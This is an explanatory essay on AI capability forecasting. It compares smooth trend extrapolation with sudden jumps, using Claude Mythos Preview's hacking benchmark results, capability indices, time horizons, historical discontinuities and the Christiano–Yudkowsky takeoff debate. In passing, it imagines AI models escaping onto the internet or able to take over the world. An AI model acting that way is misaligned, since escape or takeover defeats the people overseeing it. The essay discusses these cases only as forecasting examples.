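# Sudden capability jumps and smooth trends in AI forecasting

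## What a trend and a jump are, and how they are measured

To predict what AI systems will be able to do next year, forecasters usually start by plotting earlier systems' scores on standard tests against release dates, fitting a line or curve, and extending it. This method, called trend extrapolation, has worked fairly well because the measured ability of the best AI models has mostly risen smoothly. Occasionally, though, a model scores far above what the earlier trend predicted for its release date. This is a jump (some writers say "discontinuity"), and forecasters must then decide how far to trust the old trend.

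On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such strong hacking skills that the company offered it only to selected partners. A month later *How good is Mythos?*, an essay in the newsletter Point Estimate, combined results from the public hacking tests and put the model 0.75 months ahead of trend. In June *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put it about seven months ahead. The essay's 90th percentile was 2.6 months, below the bottom of Epoch AI's 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The two analyses used different tests and, in part, different checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. Understanding how two careful analyses of public data could differ so much also requires knowing what the tests contain and how analysts convert a test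 score into a number of months.

### What the tests contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In hacking benchmarks, a vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it, such as an input that corrupts a program's memory so that it runs the attacker's code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which proves the break-in. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which the model must chain many such steps into one attack. Epoch AI stresses that finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills. A model can improve greatly at one and only slightly at the other, so "hacking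 ability" is a mixture of skills even before any scores are averaged.

Trend lines usually follow the frontier, the best result that any model has achieved up to a given date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* computes it as a running maximum, so a new model joins the frontier only if it beats every earlier one, and the frontier never falls. The trend also depends on whose models are included. Anthropic's models had long trailed OpenAI's on general ability, so a strong Anthropic model could be far above the trend for Anthropic's own releases but close to the trend for all companies' models. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that this was true of Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos #3*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed whether Naam's analysis was meaningful.

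Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. One example is Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks taken from competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks, and both Mythos Preview and its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 solved every one on every attempt, according to the reference page *Cybench*, so the scores don't show whether one model is more capable. A benchmark can also saturate below 100%, because some contain faulty questions that models can answer correctly only by luck.

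### Putting many tests on one scale

Since single benchmarks saturate within months or a few years, a longer trend needs many of them joined together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for Mythos Preview came from a narrower version, the Cyber-ECI, built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its core is one equation:

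score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A far weaker model scores near 0% and a far stronger one near 100%, with an S-shaped curve between them. Ho and colleagues chose that shape because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability, except where a test is much too hard or much too easy for the model. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once, using the overlaps between tests to put them on a common scale. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume the straight-line rise over time that the frontier turns out to show.

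The same gain in capability can raise benchmark scores by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08). The gain also depends on where the model starts on the curve. The equation for ARC-AGI gives an expected score of about 96% at a capability of 160 and about 99% at 170, a gain of less than four percentage points, compared with 47 between 140 and 150.

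The real trouble comes from running the equation backwards, which is what anyone does who infers ability from a score. If s is the score, then

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

A rise from 50% to 54% on ARC-AGI implies a capability gain of less than one point, while a rise from 95% to 99% implies a gain of nearly eight points, or about half a year of progress at recent rates. Near the maximum score, a few faulty questions or lucky guesses can therefore look like a jump, and a real jump can change the score too little for anyone to notice.

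Sources also disagree about whether the scale's units are equal. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a move from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110. The essay *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, and it means that the smoothness of a long curve depends partly on the choice of scale. It matters less for measuring a single jump, which only requires neighbouring stretches of the scale to be comparable.

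The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI extended this trend in September 2026 and projected a score of 169.9 for the end of the year, with a 90% prediction interval from 166.2 to 176.3. The interval is ten points wide, or more than eight months of progress, so a new frontier model could be a few months ahead of or behind the trend line and still be consistent with it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on its release on 23 April 2026, when the trend line was at 160.1, and that difference is well within the ordinary scatter.

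### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is easier to interpret than its score in index points, which have no meaning outside the index. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in 2025 for work that is mainly software engineering. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time skilled people on most of the tasks and estimate the times for the rest, then run the model six times on each task. They fit an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and take the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80% as the time horizon.

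The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does the same for hacking, mostly at the 80% level. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains one result, a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. This means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set and the model may use 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) on each. The 16 minutes is the human expert's time, and models usually finish much faster. A model's odds of success can also vary between tasks of the same length. On tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

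The measured horizon depends on the required success rate and the set of tasks, so a horizon quoted without them is close to useless. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, which required only 50% success and used its own tasks, got about three hours for the best models of February 2026.

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the doubling time for hacking was 4.7 months. At that rate a 16-minute horizon grows to 32 minutes after 4.7 months, 64 minutes after 9.4 months, and about 94 minutes after a year. Doubling every seven months makes the horizon a little more than three times as long in a year, while doubling every 3.5 months, the recent pace according to *METR Time Horizons*, makes it about ten times as long. Forecasters plot horizons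 on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line.

### Counting months ahead

"Months ahead of trend" means how much later the old trend would have reached the new result. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. On 1 January the trend line is at 160, and a company releases a model that scores 168. The model is 8 points above the line, which puts it 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 months ahead. The old trend would have reached 168 in mid-July. For time horizons, the gap is measured in doublings instead of points. If the trend predicted one hour and the model manages two, the model is one doubling time ahead.

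A model's lead in months depends heavily on the trend line it is measured against. Eight points above a line that rises by only 6 points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, would be a lead of 16 months. AISI put the doubling time for hacking at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months three months later, a change that would cut the lead of a model one doubling above the line by the same amount. The lead also depends on whether the analyst leaves the suspected jump out of the fit, as *How good is Mythos?* did, because including it pulls the line up towards it.

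The measured size of a jump also depends on the date used for each model. The same essay dated every other model by its general release but had to date Mythos Preview by its announcement, because the public could not yet use it. Its author points out that this makes the model look further ahead of the trend. Each month between announcement and general release would take a month off its lead, because the trend line keeps rising.

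### What later models can do

A single model gives only one point, and later points can follow three paths. They can return to the old line. A frontier cannot fall, so the record in the invented example stays at 168 until the old line reaches that level in July, then rises with the line. Later points can also run parallel to the old line, so that progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, which is a level shift. Or they can pull away from the old line, which is a slope change, a lasting change in the rate of progress. The table continues the example and assumes a new rate of 20 points a year for the slope change.

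| | After 3 months | After 12 months | Months ahead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old line | 163.75 | 175 | – |
| Return to the old line | 168 | 175 | 0 |
| Level shift | 171.75 | 183 | 6.4 |
| Slope change | 173 | 188 | 10.4 |

After three months, the level shift and the slope change are only 1.25 points apart. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, GPT-5.5 Pro, extends about three points either way, so early results are not enough to tell which of the two is happening.

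The ECI frontier has changed slope at least once. Epoch AI found that its rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024. The first few results after a jump can leave it unclear whether progress has returned to the old trend, as happened with Mythos Preview. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months before, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay that reads the values off Anthropic's graph. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored on the old trend line. This is weak evidence of a return to the trend, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview and so never joined the frontier, and leaked information suggests that it belongs to a smaller class of model.

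### Real, lasting, important

People who argue about jumps often conflate three questions. The first is whether the model's ability really rose, or whether the test, the token budget or the choice of trend line produced the gap. The second is whether the jump will last, which we can learn only from later models' results. The third is whether the jump matters enough that someone should act.

The third does not follow from the second, though people often treat it as if it did. In the invented example, suppose that a model at level 168 can break into software that hospitals use. The hospitals' preparation time, meaning how long they need before such a capability becomes widely available, is seven months. Trusting the trend line, they expected level 168 in mid-July and began work on 1 December. If the model goes on general sale on 1 January, they have had one month and are six months short, whether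 later models return to the old line, run parallel to it or pull away. A lasting jump may require no action if it doesn't carry models past a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. A model exactly on the trend line can also cross such a threshold.

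## The case for trusting the trend

Many forecasters conclude that a surprising score from one model should change a forecast only a little, because the trend line rests on years of results from many models. The score may also be luck. Among dozens of new models, a few will score well above the line because a test happened to suit them. Those are the models people talk about, so the next results will usually look more ordinary. But a real breakthrough would also produce a surprising score, so luck alone can't justify trusting the trend. Forecasters also need a reason to expect smooth progress, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential one.

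### Small steps in crowded fields

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would come through a breakthrough by one small group or through accelerating progress across the whole economy. He expected the latter, and made the testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

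Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. If the finished thing would be enormously valuable, the slightly worse version should be valuable too, which gives people good reason to build it as soon as they can. In Christiano's example, a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and whoever paid for it would have made huge profits for six months. When many investors are looking for such opportunities, somebody takes each one as it appears, so every new system is a small step beyond the last.

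This only works if the field is crowded and the people in it are trying to improve what forecasters are measuring. Both conditions came up when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Christiano answered that individual programmers had set the earlier records in Go, and that a jump should be expected when a large laboratory takes over such a neglected problem. Even then, he thought, AlphaGo was only a few years ahead. In a crowded field, the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He expects sudden gains "all the time" within individual AI projects, but rarely at the frontier. Ramez Naam's claim that Mythos Preview was far above Anthropic's own trend but close to the industry's would fit this pattern.

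The difference between chimpanzees and humans is a precedent for sudden jumps, because a modest change in the brain produced an animal that can build nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that it matters whether anyone is optimising the quantity being measured. Evolution was never selecting for the ability to build reactors, and traits nobody is optimising can change very quickly. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise steadily. Yudkowsky thinks the precedent shows that one small design change can unlock many abilities at once, whatever the designer was aiming at.

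The 2025 essay *Foom and doom 1* takes Yudkowsky's side of the argument but accepts part of the historical claim. It agrees that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. The exceptions it lists include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

Christiano says he would expect a jump if a new competitor that had been improving faster than the incumbents overtook them in one large step, if total research spending rose tenfold in a single year, or if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds. His argument therefore supports some trends more than others. It gives a good reason to expect small steps in hacking ability if AI companies compete on it directly, but a much weaker one if hacking ability is largely a by-product of better programming.

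### Searching history for jumps

If Christiano is right about technology in general, jumps should be uncommon in the historical record. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for them. Its totals changed as the project grew, so the counts below all come from the 12 April 2020 version of its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly (AI Impacts, 2019). Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. By April 2020 they had completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs.

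For each new record, they calculated how many years of earlier progress had arrived early:

years ahead = (new record − last record) / earlier progress per year − years since last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. Where past growth had been exponential, the researchers extrapolated an exponential curve instead of a straight line. Because they measured from the last record, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a jump.

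AI Impacts called a jump "substantial" if it was ten years ahead of the previous trend and "large" if it was a hundred years ahead. It also called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new record clearly departed from a well-established trend. This last condition relies on judgement, but that is hard to avoid. The data on book production, for example, had one point every fifty or a hundred years, and a noisy series like that will sometimes be a century away from the best guess even when nothing remarkable has happened.

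Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had at least one large one. The researchers found 88 substantial jumps from 63 events, since one event can break several records. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) lists them: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones.

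Nuclear weapons were among the most extreme jumps. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, this ratio rose from about 0.5 to about 2, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, raised it to about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, that would have taken some 5,600 years, and AI Impacts, using its full data, put the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Grace notes that the bomb drew on a new source of energy, that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and that the Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. She also notes that physicists understood the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale. Christiano's argument doesn't apply in this last respect, because nobody could have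 benefited from building a slightly worse bomb ten years earlier without knowing that such a bomb was possible.

Even a famous breakthrough can leave a trend almost unchanged. AI Impacts examined penicillin, another good candidate for a sudden jump, and found that its effect on syphilis, one of its most important early uses, was gradual. American deaths from the disease did fall steeply around the time the drug arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. Neither deaths nor cases were ever as much as ten years ahead of trend. The previous treatment, nicknamed the "magic bullet", worked almost as well on patients who took it, although it sounds terrible to take. Grace wondered whether a measure that included the misery of treatment would show a jump, but that change didn't look abrupt either, because treatment was already improving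 quickly. Not long before, doctors had relied on mercury and had begun deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

### How rare is rare?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one jump that was both large and robust, which is hardly rare. The researchers treat this figure as an upper bound at best, because they deliberately looked for abrupt cases. Other choices lowered the figure, since they examined certain trends for only short periods and required a clear earlier trend, which excludes jumps in poorly recorded ones. But looking for abrupt cases probably distorted the figure more. Grace came away thinking that jumps were more common than she had supposed, "though still not that common".

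The 32% also counts a jump at any point in the period the researchers examined, which spans thousands of years for some trends. In an average trend, the chance of a large, robust jump in any given year was about 0.1%, and only 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These figures are more useful than the 32% for predicting next year's record. But such jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in an average trend, so a forecaster who ignores them will be right nearly every year but occasionally very wrong.

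The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list not compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and judged that 19 had advanced discontinuously, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the list. Guessing that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, he got four in 50, which he rounded up to about 10%. Although his list is fairer, his measurements are less precise because he relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement. He admitted that his interest in the subject might lead him to see too many jumps, but he also suspected that the robustness test excluded real ones, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. He raised his estimate to about 30% for AI, but said he had no principled method for doing so.

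Neither count is low enough to rule out a jump in AI. Defenders of the trend reply that many of the jumps were in things nobody was trying very hard to improve. AI Impacts' own classification gives them some support. It separates "features", which are desirable but not the main point of a product, from measures of how well the product does its job.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
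|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These figures include jumps that were not robust, and six performance trends is a very small sample. But the pattern is the one Christiano would predict. The Paris Gun sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. Its makers wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and didn't care about altitude. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* accordingly limits its claim to "natural and desirable metrics", on which it says jumps of more than about ten years seem rare.

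I am uneasy about any rule that lets a forecaster decide, after seeing a jump, that the measure wasn't natural.

Nuclear weapons show that a by-product can be dangerous whether or not anyone was trying to improve it. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs were only competitive with firebombing on cost, once the Manhattan Project is included, and that they became about ten times cheaper by 1950. It also suggests that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been strategically decisive. Cost was arguably the more natural measure, but anyone who tracked only cost would have missed the weapons' strategic importance.

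A more basic problem with applying these base rates to Mythos Preview is that AI Impacts counted a jump as substantial only if it was at least ten years ahead of trend. It found none that large in either of its two AI trends. A chess program four years ahead of trend in 2008 did not qualify, and neither did AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Both leads were much longer than the seven months that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model ten years ahead of trend would need a time horizon almost 50 million times longer than expected, or roughly 1,500 years instead of 16 minutes. The investigation is useful evidence about enormous jumps, but it doesn't show how often AI models are half a year ahead of trend.

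### Why averages look smooth

Some of the smoothness in AI trends comes from the way analysts combine results. Suppose an index is the plain average of scores on 40 skills, and a new model gains 40 points on one skill and one point on each of the others. The index rises by slightly less than two points, so the large gain does not stand out in the index. Epoch AI's general index is not a plain average, but it similarly mutes a leap on one benchmark because it fits a single capability estimate to the model's scores on all the tests.

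How much the averaging hides depends on whether the skills jump together. If *s* is the typical size of a surprise in one skill, *n* is the number of skills, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their surprises, then

typical surprise in the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If 16 skills are unrelated (ρ = 0), their average is a quarter as jumpy as each skill. If ρ is 0.5, the average is 73% as jumpy. Averaging therefore hides a jump in hacking alone far better than it hides a jump in general ability. A smooth general index is good evidence that general ability has risen smoothly, but poor evidence that any one skill has.

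Combining results from several developers also smooths a trend. If one company releases a model every January that gains 12 points, its record climbs in yearly steps of 12. If three equally good companies also release models in April, July and October, the industry's record can climb by three points a quarter. But the industry's record is the highest score from any company, so combining results doesn't shrink one that is far above everyone else's.

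A record set by the fastest of several technologies can jump even when each technology improves smoothly. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909. Grace points out that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as liners. The speed record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped by the equivalent of about 350 years of earlier progress, although aircraft had been improving step by step. People who trust trends would benefit from following those of individual technologies too. Grace thinks that someone who had followed rocket speeds separately could have predicted the similar jump that ballistic missiles caused in 1957.

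### What to expect after an outlier

On this view, the record set by a surprising model should stand for a while as the old trend line catches up. Rivals should match it within months because they have been working on much the same problems. The models released after Mythos Preview could soon test that prediction. Forecasts for several years ahead should barely change unless several later results are also above the old line.

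The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that steepened as the earlier data did. As far as Grace can tell, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built it because he thought it would be a good idea. It lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

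The superconductor of 1987, by contrast, was 140 years ahead of trend, and afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace found that this pattern was more common. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Only 20 trends had any jumps, so at least 14 of the 20 changed pace at one of them. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and many of the 88 individual jumps may not have changed the pace of progress. Even so, it is the most serious evidence against the view in its supporters' favourite data set, because it suggests that a jump often starts a period of faster progress.

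The invented index from earlier, which rises by 15 points a year and has just had a model land 6.4 months ahead, shows the size of the disagreement. A year later the old line will be at 175, a level shift would put the frontier at 183, and a slope change would put it at 188. A forecaster who gives these outcomes chances of 70%, 20% and 10% should expect 177.9, only 2.3 months above the old line. Someone impressed by Grace's finding might prefer 30%, 20% and 50%, and should expect 183.1, or 6.5 months above it. Trusting the trend adds little error when the first set of chances is right. When the pace has changed, the error keeps growing. After the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to around April 2024, anyone who kept extending the old line would have been about seven points too low after one year and 14 after two.

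## The case for expecting jumps

A forecaster can be right about every trend line and still not know what the next model will be able to do. The line gives a likely score for next December, but not the score at which a model can first break into a bank. If nobody knows that score, the ability will come as a surprise however smoothly the line rises. Yudkowsky made this argument to Christiano in 2021, in their debate and the discussions that followed. It does not depend on how often ships or bombs jumped ahead of trend in the past.

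### Smooth in hindsight

Much of the 2021 argument was about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Developers can measure a language model by how well it predicts the next piece of text, and the best scores on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, had been improving fairly steadily. One participant plotted them and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend. People were impressed instead by GPT-3's ability to do many tasks from a written request and a few examples, without special training for any of them.

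The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the prediction score, measured in bits per character, did not indicate this, and that nothing about a score of 0.80 explains why such a model is useful when one at 0.90 is mostly useless. Gwern imagined a forecaster who knows the trend line perfectly but cannot say at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when it will solve a well-known reasoning test, or what it will learn to do next. Asked what the graphs imply about safety, the forecaster can only suggest that the lines go straight.

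Yudkowsky accepts that smooth trends may underlie everything, and that somebody will be able to point to them afterwards. But he argues that we can't use them to date new abilities in advance, because we haven't watched AI develop on several other planets and so don't know which abilities appear at which scores. His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who correctly forecast that by about 2010 a $10 million supercomputer would do ten trillion operations a second, perhaps as many as a human brain. The forecast didn't help predict when human-level AI would arrive, because nobody knew how much computing it needed.

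He also denies that a small change in a design must have a small effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and growth depends on the ratio of new neutrons to old ones. An increase in this ratio from 0.999 to 1.001 would look small and smooth on a plot, but after 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would have become about 22 billion instead of about 45.

Christiano replied by offering to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky chose, and asked him to name a jump in advance. Others on his side pointed to a Google chatbot. As its prediction score improved, people's ratings of how sensible its replies were rose almost in a straight line. They also found it suspicious that the abilities that improved in jumps always seemed to be hard to measure.

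Direct tests of hacking have narrowed this gap since 2021 but haven't closed it. Forecasters no longer have to guess whether a model can break into a network from how well it predicts the next word. But even a forecaster who knew that next year's best model would have an 80% time horizon of two hours would have to work out which real networks would take an expert two hours to break into.

Two other parts of the argument are weaker. One is Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano, who expects the runner-up in a crowded field to be close behind the leader. Yudkowsky said he had heard that Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, despite having billions of people to choose from and almost unlimited money. The story is second-hand, and it is about people, whose talents are not redesigned every few months as AI systems are. Christiano said past AI benchmarks were a much closer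 comparison, which seems right.

The other part concerns base rates. Suppose an alien tells someone in 1800 that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger argued that the history of boats and buildings would be almost useless for estimating what else the bomb might destroy, because that depends on how the bomb works. The AI researcher Rohin Shah said he would still start from a base rate of perhaps 5% and revise it substantially if the physics really was new, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist, worried that if he accepted Bensinger's reasoning, he would also have to believe many start-ups that promise to transform their industries.

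That dispute is about whether the first human-level AI will be drastically better than anything before it. A model can be seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview was, without a breakthrough comparable to new physics.

### More is different

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, likes extrapolating trends and finds the case against it troubling. His essay series *More Is Different for AI* takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce something different in kind. Steinhardt's *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022) gives four examples of such changes in machine learning.

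The first example was cheaper storage. Warren Weaver suggested translating by statistics in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 by 1990. The second was cheaper computing, which made it practical to train deep neural networks. These do worse than simpler methods on small amounts of data but far better on large amounts. The third was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples. The last was "grokking", which researchers described in 2021. They trained networks on small mathematical puzzles. After 1,000 steps, the networks had learned the training examples perfectly but failed on nearly all new ones. Their scores on new examples suddenly rose at around 100,000 steps and were almost perfect by a million.

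Steinhardt dates the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. He concludes that pure extrapolation is self-defeating, since one of the trends is that trends break more and more often. The argument is clever, but four dates are weak evidence. Anyone listing examples from memory will think of recent ones first, as Steinhardt concedes in a footnote, and grokking in a small network matters far less than the arrival of deep learning. More modestly, he advises machine-learning researchers to move closer to an even split between data and reasoning about what might be different next time. He thinks most of them rely about 95% on data and 5% on such reasoning, and puts himself at 70 to 30.

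### How a jump can happen

Some abilities seem to appear only above a certain scale. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, notes that people now use the word "emergent" for abilities that arise suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. In one test, models added and subtracted three-digit numbers and multiplied two-digit ones. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did far better. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion. Someone forecasting from GPT-3's threshold would therefore have expected LaMDA to improve at about a fifth of the size it actually needed.

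Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* describes a rival explanation: scoring rules that are harsh on small models create many of these leaps. But a smoother score helps a forecaster only if it predicts when the ability will arrive. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei reports that one analysis using such a score did not make the leap predictable from small models alone, and calls it an open question whether a better one could.

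An ability that appears sharply as models grow may still develop gradually over time, depending on how quickly developers scale up. In Steinhardt's example of translation by GPT-3, the score on a standard scale called BLEU rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters. If the largest models had quadrupled in size every year, that rise would have taken a year, and the versions in between would have given some warning. But a company can also take a much bigger step. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. At a fourfold increase a year, that growth would have taken nearly three and a half years. To the public, any ability with a threshold between those two sizes appeared all at once.

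A model's success rate on a task that requires several skills at once can jump even when none of those skills has a special relationship to scale. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model succeeds at each of 19 steps 99% of the time but always fails the other one, so it never completes the attack. A new model succeeds at that step 90% of the time and is otherwise no better. If the steps are independent, it completes the attack 0.99¹⁹ × 0.9 = 74% of the time. An index that averaged the 20 skills would rise by only 4.5 percentage points.

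The same arithmetic produces a less abrupt jump when all the skills improve together. A model that is 80% reliable on each of 20 steps completes the attack about 1% of the time. Its success rate rises to 12% at 90% reliability, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. Forecasters who know the number of steps and the model's reliability on each can predict this rise, but those who record only completed attacks see almost none for years and then a steep increase. Real attacks are easier than this calculation implies, because the model can often retry a failed step or find a way around it.

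New training methods also cause jumps. In the summer of 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It raised the record on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, from 7% to 50%. The computing power and other ingredients were already available, and the record had stayed low largely because nobody had yet combined them at that scale.

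The last mechanism is a change in how long companies wait to release finished models. Suppose every company releases its models six months after training them. The public trend then runs six months behind the real frontier, without outsiders noticing. If one company releases a model as soon as it is ready, that model appears six months ahead of the trend, even though nobody's research has sped up. If companies instead hold models back longer than usual, public progress stalls and then catches up in one large step, which only returns it to the trend.

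Delays this long occur. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), a participant in two forecasting contests reported declining to answer a question about one benchmark after learning GPT-4's score on it "many months before the public".

### How well forecasters have done

Forecasts written down beforehand are better evidence of surprise than claims made afterwards. In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the record score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) reports the first results. On MATH, where the record was 6.9% when the contest opened, the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual record was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering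 school and university subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on recognising actions in video, and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading images.

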